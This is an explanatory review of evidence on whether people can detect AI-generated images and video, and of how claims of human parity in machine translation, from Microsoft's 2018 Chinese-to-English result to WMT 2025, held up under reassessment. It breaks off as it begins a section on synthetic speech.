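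There is weaker evidence that experience helps. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), people who said they had more experience of viewing and creating AI images tended to be better at spotting them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found the same for people who often encountered AI images, although the correlation was modest (0.25 on phones and 0.13 on computers). Neither result shows that exposure improves detection, since people who are already good at spotting AI images may take more interest in them. Kim and Kim say their data can't show whether the public has improved.

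### Newer generators

Kim and Kim found that people were better at telling real portraits from fakes when the fakes came from two newer systems, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. In July 2025, they gave each system a photograph, had it write a prompt to recreate the picture, and used that prompt to make the fake. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 volunteers judged 20 portraits each and were right 85.2% of the time.

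A reanalysis in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) puts accuracy at 85.7% for the photographs and 84.7% for the AI portraits, so participants were not simply calling everything fake. These rates give a sensitivity of about 2.1, higher than the 1.64 for artists' rendered portraits in 2015. On phones, the people who did best tended to say they had looked at texture or noticed that a face resembled a painting.

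Unlike participants in earlier studies, the volunteers had chosen to play what was presented as a game, and they began with four practice portraits and feedback. The gap between 85% and Nightingale and Farid's 48% is probably too large for these differences to explain fully. StyleGAN2 made only portraits, while ChatGPT and Imagen 3 can be prompted for almost any kind of image. Farid had already suspected, but not tested, that faces from the earlier text-to-image diffusion systems were slightly less realistic than GAN faces.

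How well people identify AI-generated pictures also depends on who chooses the pictures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 participants on 120 deliberately difficult images, a mix of photographs and carefully selected output from the image generator Midjourney. Participants were right only 54% of the time and improved little when they tried again. The title fairly describes those pictures but not everything that Midjourney makes. A hand-picked set is a realistic test of deception, because some people publish only their best attempts, but it is a poor guide to a generator's typical output.

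Knowing the person may not help viewers much either in telling generated images from real photographs. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extended the claim to familiar faces.

Video should be harder to fake than still images because a generator has to keep the frames consistent. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI ones, each silent and 8 to 12 seconds long. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked, and they were right 60% of the time overall. They identified 79% of the AI clips made by animating a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from text alone.

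People called 57% of the Veo 3 clips real, compared with 64% of the real footage, a sensitivity of only about 0.2. But there were just six Veo 3 clips, and the designers had picked the best of several attempts at each. Viewers called about 47% of all clips AI-generated, when half of them were, so the averages don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic. That bias appears only in the nature scenes, where people misjudged slightly more than half of the real footage.

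Selection also affects later video results. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), researchers made clips with Veo 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora 2 and screened them for visual realism. They then used a pilot test to help choose the final 21 by how hard the clips were to classify, so accuracy on a set like this depends on the screening as well as the generators.

### Where the gap has closed

The gap between generated pictures and photographs has closed most clearly for front-facing portraits from GANs that specialise in faces. By early 2022, untrained people looking at one such portrait on a screen could not tell it from a photograph. By 2025, people of typical ability could not do so even after five minutes of training and with a real face beside it.

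The gap had nearly closed by 2025 for hand-picked Midjourney images and short, silent Veo 3 clips, although the evidence comes from small samples. It was still wide in mid-2025 for portraits from ChatGPT and Imagen 3 that weren't hand-picked. Even the studies published in 2026 used generators from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether people can still spot the output of the systems in use at the end of 2026.

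## The 2018 claim that machines matched human translators from Chinese to English

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its new system had matched professional translators from Chinese to English, and it released the translations along with the raters' scores. Later that year, two other groups retested the same output by different methods. Researchers have rarely retested old AI-generated pictures this way to see whether people would still take them for photographs.

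### Google's claim in 2016

For ten years, Google Translate used phrase-based translation, which breaks a sentence into words and phrases and translates them largely independently. In September 2016, Google began replacing it with neural translation, in which a network processes the whole sentence before producing the translation word by word. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, announced that the new system was already handling all Chinese-to-English translation on Google's apps and website, about 18 million translations a day.

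In the accompanying technical paper, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), bilingual raters scored translations of sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system had closed 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. From French to English, it averaged 5.34, almost matching the human translators' 5.40. Wu and colleagues wrote that in some cases the human and machine translations were "nearly indistinguishable", but only for the "relatively simplistic and isolated sentences" in their test.

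Le and Schuster called machine translation "by no means solved". It made errors that they thought a human translator would never make, such as translating a sentence without considering the paragraph or page around it. HotHardware, a technology site, titled its report *Google Translate Has Reached Human-Like Accuracy Thanks To Neural Machine Translation Engine*.

### What Microsoft tested

Hassan and his colleagues at Microsoft used about 2,000 sentences from online newspapers. The sentences came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition. The team compared nine English versions of these sentences, including three produced by variants of their new system. They also ordered a new human translation from a professional agency, whose translators were told not to use online translation tools.

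Bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, scored each translation's accuracy from 0 to 100. They saw single sentences in random order, without the rest of the article, and did not know who or what had produced each translation. Hassan and colleagues mixed in some deliberately damaged translations and excluded raters who failed to mark them down. For the main result, they ran the same test three times on one sample of sentences and combined the scores.

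| English version | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output that people had corrected | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google's public translation service | 54.1 |

The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, which met the paper's definition of human parity. On each of three other samples of sentences, the new human translation scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than the best variant of Microsoft's system, though none of these differences was significant on its own.

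Hassan and colleagues also looked for errors in 500 of their best system's translations. They found wrong words in 7.6% of the sentences, grammatical errors in 6.3% and missing words in 5.5%. They did not check the human translation in the same way, so readers cannot tell from these numbers whether the machine or the human translation had more errors.

### From the paper to the headlines

The paper's title, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, specifies the languages and the type of text, but not that raters judged sentences out of context. Slator, a news site for the language industry, pointed out that Microsoft had put its claim in the title, whereas Google had put its own carefully hedged remark on page 18 of a technical paper.

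In its main announcement, Microsoft said that the system could translate "sentences of news articles" as well as a person, but cautioned that this did not mean translation was solved. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, called the test a "best-case situation" because so much Chinese and English text was available for training. A short post on the company's product blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (Microsoft, 2018), was less careful. It opened with the claim that the system could translate "with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English" and mentioned news only when describing the test.

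Press coverage then dropped most of the qualifications. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft claims breakthrough with AI that translates news* (2018) began by describing an AI that could translate "text" as accurately as a human, and specified sentences from Chinese news articles only in the next paragraph. TechRadar's headline was *Microsoft's new AI translates Chinese-to-English as well as a human translator*. Readers who then tried Microsoft's public translation service would have been using a different system. In Microsoft's own test, an October 2017 version of the public service had scored 12.5 points below the new human translation.

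Within a week of the claim, *MT Reaches Human Quality?* by CSA Research, a firm that studies the language industry, reported criticisms that Google's Macduff Hughes had made of translation tests in general. One example was the Spanish sentence "Fue a la tienda", which a machine might translate as "He went to the store". A rater who sees only that sentence will accept the translation, even if the rest of the story is about a woman. CSA Research also doubted the human translations used for comparison, because translators paid by the word have an incentive to work fast and carelessly.

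### Texts that began in English

Chinese journalists had written only about half of the test sentences. The other half was English news that human translators had put into Chinese. WMT did this to save money, because the same pairs of texts could then test translation in both directions. So for about half of the test, Microsoft's system was translating English news back into English.

Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, features researchers call translationese. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, measured vocabulary in the two halves of the test by dividing the number of different words by the total. In samples of about the same length, the ratio was 13% higher for the original Chinese.

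They then had five bilingual people rank three translations of each sentence: the new human translation, one by Microsoft's best system and one by Google Translate. The raters judged 503 sentences in their original order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after each one. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into a score for each translation. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a statistically significant difference. On sentences originally written in English, Microsoft's system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

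Microsoft's original ratings had the same pattern. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the scores behind the headline result by each text's original language.

| | Written in Chinese | Written in English | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Different sentences rated | 92 | 89 | 181 |

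The overall tie averaged two different results: the machine scored 2.8 points below the human translators on sentences originally written in Chinese and 3.8 points above them on the rest. The first result is the relevant one for anyone who wants to read Chinese newspapers in English. The scores come from the original raters, so more demanding later readers can't explain it. When Toral and colleagues analysed all of Microsoft's ratings for sentences written in Chinese, including those from the other samples, the human lead was statistically significant.

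Graham and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the split, because 92 sentences is a small sample. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but many were repeated ratings of the same sentences. But the direction of the effect is well established. In the 2017 and 2018 WMT competitions, 28 of 30 Chinese-to-English systems scored higher on text originally written in English, and the average difference across all 30 was 3.6 points.

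Poor human translation may also have helped the machine in the half of the test that was originally written in English. One English original described "a front-row seat to the stunning architecture" of the Los Angeles Central Library. The Chinese version had its words in the wrong order, and the human translation back into English began "Take a look of the astounding architecture". Microsoft's system produced "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture", which is better English. Toral and colleagues suspected that the human version was either the work of an inexperienced translator or lightly corrected machine output.

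### Amateur and professional raters

Two of the five people in that experiment were professional translators. The other three were language technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers with advanced English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 2.25 in the professionals' rankings and Microsoft's system scored 1.20. The difference in the researchers' rankings was smaller, 1.32 against 0.94, and not statistically significant.

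The professionals also agreed with each other more. Toral and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = [P(A) − P(E)] / [1 − P(E)]

Here P(A) is how often two raters agreed and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the researchers. Both figures are low, and even experienced translators often disagreed about which version was better.

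The raters weren't told which version was human, which made it harder for the professional translators among them to act on any motive they might have to prefer human work. The professionals were also willing to mark the human version down. In one case, the human translator left the word "loft" out of a sentence about a building, and both professionals ranked that version below the machine's.

Two professionals are too few to show much about professionals in general, and the three researchers were a different kind of rater from Microsoft's crowd workers. But the result fits earlier work, which Toral and colleagues cite, in which crowd workers were more lenient towards machine translation than professionals were in all 11 languages tested.

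### Single sentences and whole articles

Expertise wasn't enough for a reliable comparison when raters saw only isolated sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience and showed them the human and machine translations together. All the articles were originally written in Chinese. Four raters saw the Chinese alongside the translations and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Another four saw only the translations and chose the one in better English. Both groups judged some single sentences and some whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

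| | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When these professionals compared single sentences for meaning, the machine's lead was small enough to be chance, so they reached the same verdict as Microsoft's crowd workers. They preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin when they compared whole articles. Excluding ties, the human share of their choices rose from 46% for single sentences to 58% for whole articles. If every choice were independent, a shift that large would happen by chance about once in 75 times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because a few people made all the choices.

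Raters who judged the English preferred the human version even in single sentences. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning. The result surprised Läubli and colleagues, because researchers generally considered smooth English the main strength of neural translation. They suggest that the machine may have done better on meaning partly because it translated more literally, which may have appealed to native Chinese speakers.

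An article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, shows how context can reveal an error. One Chinese sentence says that Zhang spends little time with family. Chinese doesn't need a word for "his" or "her" here, but natural English does, and Microsoft's system wrote "Zhang Binbin and his family gathered less". A rater who saw only this sentence, and had never heard of Zhang, could object to the clumsy verb but could not know that "his" was wrong. Later in the article, the system wrote that Zhang rarely talked about "their hard work". A reader of the whole article would see the pronoun for the same person change from "his" to "their". The human translator wrote "her parents" and "she" throughout.

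The error happened because the system translated each sentence separately and had to guess. Hughes's Spanish example shows the same kind of mistake. The system was also inconsistent with names. In a six-sentence article about an app, it used three different names for the app, including "Twitter Move Car", while the human translator used "WeChat Move the Car" throughout.

### Which human translation?

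Whether a machine matches human translators also depends on which translators it is compared with. Microsoft's raters gave WMT's human translation only 62.1, almost the same as Sogou's system. Slator noticed that the same method would therefore have shown Sogou reaching parity with that translation a year earlier. Hassan and colleagues knew that the WMT translation contained errors, so they ordered a new one, which set a harder standard than they needed to meet.

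Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested a second human translation, from a different agency that had a native English speaker check the text. Professionals reading whole articles preferred its meaning to the machine's by 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they clearly preferred its English. When they compared the two human translations directly, they preferred the meaning of the one Microsoft had ordered by 64% to 27%.

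A bilingual team member then checked 150 sentences of each translation for errors, with access to the rest of the article but without knowing which translation was which.

| Sentences out of 150 with at least one | Microsoft's system | Human translation ordered by Microsoft | Human translation from the other agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 85 | 51 | 52 |
| Missing word | 56 | 37 | 69 |
| Wrong name | 30 | 16 | 19 |
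| Wrong word order | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Error visible only in context | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Error of any kind | 118 | 81 | 103 |

The other agency's translation had more sentences with missing words than the machine's. Its editors had apparently made the English smoother by dropping content, such as the detail that a series of business meetings was recent. A machine could match this translation's accuracy without being as accurate as a careful translator.

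The annotator found a wrong word in 57% of the machine's sentences, while Hassan and colleagues had reported 7.6% for the same system. The samples differed, but most of the gap must come from stricter marking, since the annotator also found errors in more than half of the sentences in the better human translation. An error count means little without a comparison, but the annotator, working blind, found errors in many more of the machine's sentences than in that human translation.

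The counts also suggest that missing context was only part of the problem with Microsoft's test. Errors that clearly needed context were rare in all three translations, and the difference between 12 and 6 could be chance. Some of the wrong words and names may also have been hard to spot without the article. But a misplaced word can usually be spotted from the sentence alone, and the machine made that mistake in 17 sentences, compared with one in the better translation, so the crowd workers probably missed some ordinary mistakes too.

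### A blind test designed for weaker systems

The raters who gave Microsoft's system its high scores can hardly have been swayed by its novelty. They scored every translation on the same 100-point scale and didn't know which ones came from a machine, let alone a new one. If novelty focus affected anyone, it was more likely the people who read about the result.

The test had a weakness that had mattered less when systems were worse. A phrase-based system pieced its sentences together from fragments, so a rater could often see that something was wrong without reading further. Neural systems wrote much smoother sentences, which made their remaining errors harder to notice. The studies that had found crowd workers to be reliable raters dated from the phrase-based period, and one of them used translations from 2012.

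Rating sentences in isolation was also reasonable while researchers were only comparing machines with each other. Nearly all the systems translated one sentence at a time, so it was mostly luck if their sentences fitted together well. Human translators use the whole article, so once researchers compared machines with humans, rating isolated sentences hid an advantage that only the humans had.

The results from whole articles match what we would expect if the test was too easy. The raters answered the same question about the same kind of text, and nobody told them to look for inconsistent names or pronouns. Läubli and colleagues saw even individual raters shift towards the human translation. These results came in the same year as the claim, which makes it unlikely that people needed years with better systems to see the faults.

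Contrast with weaker systems may also have contributed. Several of the nine versions in Microsoft's test were much worse than the top ones, and Hassan and colleagues acknowledged that the mix of systems affects how good each one seems. The poor translations could have led raters to score the good ones close together near the top of the scale, as poor voices did in Cooper and Yamagishi's speech tests. Nobody has checked this by having the same kind of raters score only the best translations.

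### In Microsoft's defence

Microsoft used the field's standard test sentences, including the half originally written in English, and followed the accepted rating method. "It's not their fault," Läubli told Slator, adding that the paper's title should have claimed only that bilingual amateurs, judging sentences in isolation, rated the system's translations about the same as those by professionals. He still thought it dangerous to claim that machines matched human translators, because funders might decide that translation was solved and companies might stop paying professionals to check machine output.

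The reassessments were possible only because Microsoft published its data. Hassan also commented on a draft of the paper by Toral and colleagues. Microsoft kept its claim but later stated the limits more prominently. In *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (Microsoft, 2019), it said that the system had performed as well as human translators "in a specific scenario", and that the system had been too complex to run as a real-time service.

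The system was also a real improvement. On sentences originally written in Chinese, Microsoft's raters gave Google's public service 48.5, the new system 64.3 and the new human translation 67.1. The new system had closed about 85% of the gap between Google's service and the human translation, which would have supported an announcement that it had come close to human quality.

Graham and colleagues criticise both 2018 reassessments for using few raters, who often disagreed, and an older ranking method that WMT had abandoned. Neither team calculated beforehand how many sentences it would need to detect a difference of a given size. Still, the human translation came out ahead on original Chinese text in Microsoft's scores, in the rankings by Toral and colleagues and in the whole-article comparison. These comparisons used different raters and methods, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any one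 of them.

Läubli and colleagues recommended in 2020 that tests of human parity use professional raters, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language. They also wanted raters to judge the quality of the English separately from the accuracy of the translation, and advised against heavily editing the human translation for style. WMT had already made two of these changes in its 2019 competition, which used only original source texts and let raters see the surrounding document. An English-to-Czech system that had outscored the human translation in 2018 scored significantly below it under the new rules.

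## Machine translation since 2018

CUBBITT, the English-to-Czech system that lost its lead in 2019, was developed by a team from Charles University in Prague, Google and Oxford. Its developers called its 2018 win over a professional agency's translation "highly surprising". They doubted the test because the raters had seen sentences out of context, so they tested their claim again.

### A machine that conveyed meaning better

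In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) compared the same CUBBITT output with the same agency translation, using only articles originally written in English. Their 15 raters included six professional translators and six non-professionals with excellent English. They could read the surrounding article but did not know which translation was the machine's. They scored sentences from 53 articles on how well each translation preserved the meaning, how fluent the Czech was, and overall quality.

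| | CUBBITT scored higher | Agency scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, non-professionals | 52% | 26% |
| Meaning, professionals | 49% | 33% |
| Fluency, non-professionals | 26% | 48% |
| Fluency, professionals | 23% | 64% |
| Overall, non-professionals | 41% | 38% |
| Overall, professionals | 32% | 56% |

CUBBITT still preserved meaning better than the translation agency when professional raters judged the translations in context. Using professional raters and showing them context were the two changes that had most weakened Microsoft's claim. CUBBITT still translated each sentence separately, and missing context caused errors in 11.7% of its sentences, compared with 5.2% of the agency's. But the agency's translators more often added, dropped or distorted something.

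The professionals clearly preferred the agency's work on overall quality, because they cared more about fluency than the non-professionals did. Across all raters, CUBBITT averaged 7.4 out of 10 and the agency 7.8. The paper's full title calls the system's quality "comparable to human professionals", which is fair only if "comparable" means close rather than equal.

The lead on meaning may also have depended on the agency's instructions. For the 2019 competition, WMT explicitly told its translators not to add or remove information, and CUBBITT scored 86.9 out of 100 against 91.2 for the human translation. WMT did not score meaning separately, so we can't tell whether CUBBITT kept its lead there. Popel and colleagues acknowledged that highly qualified translators with unlimited time would probably beat any machine. CUBBITT also seemed to do better on business and politics than on the arts and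 sport, although 53 articles are too few to be sure.

The paper also describes a Turing test in which 15 people each saw 100 English sentences with a Czech translation and judged whether a person or a machine had produced it. Nine of them, including three professional translators, did not do significantly better than guessing. But the lowest score was 56%. If everyone had been guessing, about half would have scored below 50%, so the group as a whole could tell the difference, though not reliably. In a similar test of Google Translate, 15 of 16 people individually did better than chance.

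Slator joked that "achieving human-level translation" was "so 2018", now that researchers were claiming to outperform humans, but it also reported that the claim applied only to how well the translations preserved meaning. Libovický (2020), a former colleague of the Prague team, less carefully described CUBBITT's translations as better overall in his blog, *Machine Translation Weekly 52*. He also asked why machine translation still failed so often and so spectacularly if the paper had shown parity so rigorously. This was probably partly because the paper tested a competition-winning system on news translated into Czech, while most people used other systems, languages or kinds of text.

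### The "superhuman" results of 2019

WMT's 2019 competition led to three new claims, even though the organisers had tightened the rules. A Facebook system beat the human translation from English to German and matched it from English to Russian, and several systems matched a human translation from German to English. The raters, who were crowd workers and machine translation researchers, saw the sentences in order but one at a time, so they could not look ahead.

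*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested Facebook's system in all three directions, using 20 articles for each. Eight translators and six non-translators ranked the human and machine translations side by side. They could see the neighbouring sentences and open the full article.

For English-to-German translation, the translators preferred the human version 36.9% of the time and the machine's 34.9%. The result was consistent with parity, but the machine was not superhuman. Excluding ties, the human version won 51% of the choices, with a margin of error of about 5 points if each choice was independent.

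Translators preferred the human English-to-Russian translation by a significant margin (42.3% to 34.4%), as did non-translators (45.5% to 35.8%). A lack of expertise therefore can't fully explain why WMT's raters found a tie. The extra context and the direct comparison may explain the different result.

The German-to-English claim failed because of how WMT had set up the comparison. Its raters judged each English translation by how well it matched a human reference, without consulting the German. To compare machines with people, WMT had the raters judge a second human translation in the same way. This translation shared much less of its wording with the reference than the machine's did. Toral's two translators, who could read the German, preferred it to both the machine translation and the reference, so WMT's method had probably penalised it for differing from a worse translation.

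### Asking professionals to mark the errors

A ranking shows which translation people prefer but not what is wrong with the other one. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators read whole documents and highlight every error, up to five in each segment (usually a sentence). The translators gave each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The method is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), and in this version the score for a segment was

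error points = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A sentence with one wrong name and one awkward phrase would typically score 6. Purely subjective objections added nothing to the score, and a segment too garbled to analyse scored 25.

Freitag and colleagues, all at Google, applied this to translations from the 2020 competition, with six professionals for each language pair.

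| | Error points per segment | Rank in WMT's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
| Human translation B | 0.75 | 1st of 10 |
| Human translation A | 0.91 | 4th |
| Human paraphrase of a translation | 1.41 | 10th |
| Best machine by error points | 2.02 | 3rd |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| Human translation A | 3.43 | not rated |
| Human translation B | 3.62 | 9th of 9 |
| Best machine by error points | 5.03 | 1st |

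On average, the machine translations had 2.9 times as many error points as the ordinary human translations from English to German, and 1.5 times as many from Chinese to English. Human translators did worse in a few categories. They added unsupported content more often, and also left out more when translating from Chinese.

Freitag and colleagues also separated the effect of expertise from that of the scoring method. They had crowd workers and professionals score the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the full document available. For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd workers ranked them second and seventh and gave all ten versions average scores within 0.28 points of each other. Researchers relying on those crowd workers could easily have made another claim of human parity.

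These results also cast some doubt on the one 2019 claim that Toral had not refuted, because the English-to-German systems that lost so clearly in 2020 were a year newer than Facebook's. The two studies used different texts and human translations, so they don't contradict each other, but Toral had only two translators for that language pair.

Crowd workers continued to mark down human translations in later tests. In *Audio-based Crowd-sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), workers compared German-to-English translations from 2022 with an English reference. The human translation came last, whether the workers read the translations or listened to them.

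### Language models overtake the reference translations

WMT adopted error marking for some of its language pairs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the rankings from 2022 to 2024. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six pairs. The exception was Chinese to English, the direction covered by Microsoft's 2018 claim, where the human translation came 12th of 16 in 2023.

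In 2024 the best machine translation ranked above the human translations in all three language pairs. The human translation ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish. For English to German, the two human translations ranked sixth and ninth of 19. A lenient method probably doesn't explain these results, because the same kind of test had ranked human translations far ahead in 2020. For these language pairs, the gap between the best machines and the translations WMT commissioned had closed about six years after Microsoft's announcement.

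By 2024, general-purpose large language models were competing with systems built only for translation. The report on that year's competition, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and human translations in 15 language pairs. For 13 of the pairs, annotators marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100.

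| | Human translation | Best machine | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 |
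| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

(The paper's text puts the Icelandic lead at 20 points, but its results table gives the scores above.)

Professionals counted error points for the other two pairs. The human translation ranked first for Japanese to Chinese, with 3.5 points against 4.4, and tied for first for English to Korean. In total, human translations ranked first or tied for first in six of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system in most of the 15 pairs, matched or beat the human translation in ten.

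### Who judged the 2025 results

The choice of annotators may have affected these results. Professional translators, joined by linguists in one group, judged six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation came first or joint first in five. Either a paid online crowd of bilingual speakers or a university group that included researchers and students judged the other nine, and the human translation came first only in Egyptian Arabic. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 90. But the languages and translation agencies also differed, so the annotators may not be the cause.

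Two other results suggest that amateur judgment is not the whole explanation. Machines also came first in 2024, when professionals marked the errors. For the 2025 competition, a machine translation researcher with experience in human translation re-marked 40 of the Serbian documents and found that the original annotators had missed obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. In the new marking, Gemini still ranked clearly above the human translation, which rose to about the level of the next-best machines.

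### Harder texts and a weaker standard

The subtitle of the 2025 findings was "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". If the leading systems translate nearly every passage well, their scores are too close to show which is better. The organisers therefore used a program that predicts from the original text alone how hard a passage will be to translate, and kept the hardest news, speech and social media posts. For English news they used only opinion pieces, which tend to have more complex language than reports of events. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, described an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the top systems.

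Harder texts are harder for human translators too, and WMT's sponsors had hired several agencies to produce the human translations. Kocmi and colleagues warned that these were not necessarily free of errors and did not get the same checks as sworn or published translations. The machine's biggest lead was in Russian, where two AI judges had also given the human translation the lowest average score of the 13 they checked, so some of that lead probably reflects a poor human translation.

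Kim and colleagues argue that human reference translations in general are no longer a good enough standard. In the competitions they studied, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. Such errors can distort automatic scores, which depend partly on how similar a machine's output is to the reference. When they put wrong names into the references, up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems swapped places in the ranking.

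A reference translation can be a useful comparison even if it falls short of the best human work. Popel and colleagues pointed out that many customers buy translations from agencies whose staff work under time pressure. A machine that beats those translations is good enough to compete for much of that work, though it may not beat a careful specialist.

The distinction has become more visible in the 2026 competition, which included translations people wrote from scratch and machine translations people corrected. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge gave the corrected translations an average rank of 1.3 and those written from scratch 13.3. The judge may favor wording close to the original, which is common in machine output, so these ranks don't show which kind is better. WMT (2026) planned to have people compare translations side by side for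 every system except obvious failures.

Some researchers already treat human parity as settled. For example, the subtitle of *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) refers to "the Era of Human-Level Systems". That description is reasonable for some kinds of translation, but not for all.

### Where the gap has closed, by type of text

By 2025, the best machine translation systems had matched or beaten commissioned human translations of news and general text in most of the major languages tested, including Chinese, Russian, German and Spanish, but not Japanese. The 2025 scores combine news with social media, speech and fiction, so there is no separate result for news.

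Machine translation has not been shown to match human translation of literature. In 2025, machine translations of fiction scored higher than those of any other type of text, and the best system reached about 98 out of 100 when translating into both Chinese and Japanese. But the English source was two chapters of an amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. They also cautioned that annotators looking for errors may give high scores to a translation that loses the author's voice or is less enjoyable to read.

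Results vary widely among less-resourced languages, which have relatively little text for training. Human translators still clearly outperformed machines in Icelandic and Estonian, and most machines were far behind the best one. In Icelandic, for example, Gemini scored 77.6 and Anthropic's Claude 4 only 47.8. In Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, Gemini scored above the human translation. In Maasai, where the machines often wrote in Swahili instead, human and machine translations scored nearly the same. This is little evidence of parity, because annotators gave even the human translation less than 10 out of 100.

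WMT (2025) described general translation between well-resourced languages as nearly human in quality, but called translation in science, finance and law "far from being solved" because it depends on using technical terms correctly and consistently.

All these ratings are of systems from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have narrowed or closed some of the remaining gaps.

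## Synthetic speech said to sound as natural as a human voice

Companies advertised human-sounding computer voices long before Microsoft claimed human parity in translation. Claims about speech are harder to check because most of the evidence is opinion scores, which depend on who is listening and what else they hear in the test.

### Three announcements

On July 31, 2001, AT&T launched Natural Voices, a program that read text aloud. Discover's *The Mathematics of ... Artificial Speech* described one of its voices, Mike, as "cobbled together from prerecorded sounds". The New York Times' *Software Is Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice* (2001) reported AT&T's claim that the program could copy voices well enough to bring those of dead celebrities back to life. AT&T also called it "the most human-sounding computer-speech system in the world", a comparison only with other computer systems.

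These early reports mentioned flaws. The New York Times noted a few robotic tones and unnatural inflections. In HITB's *AT&T Releases 'Realistic' Voice Software* (2001), the product's manager, Bryant Parent, conceded that the voices still sounded too automatic to compare with HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Within a week, however, Gaylor's *Software Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice* (2001) circulated a digest of the newspaper's story, and the digest claimed that "the human ear cannot tell the difference". That claim is much stronger than AT&T's slogan, and neither is evidence of what listeners in 2001 could detect in a blind test.

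Fifteen years later, *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) described a neural network that generates the sound wave itself. It predicts each point from the points before it, at least 16,000 times for every second of speech. The Google DeepMind team claimed that WaveNet sounded more natural than any earlier system, but did not claim that it matched human speech. In US English, it roughly halved the gap in naturalness between the best older system and human speech.

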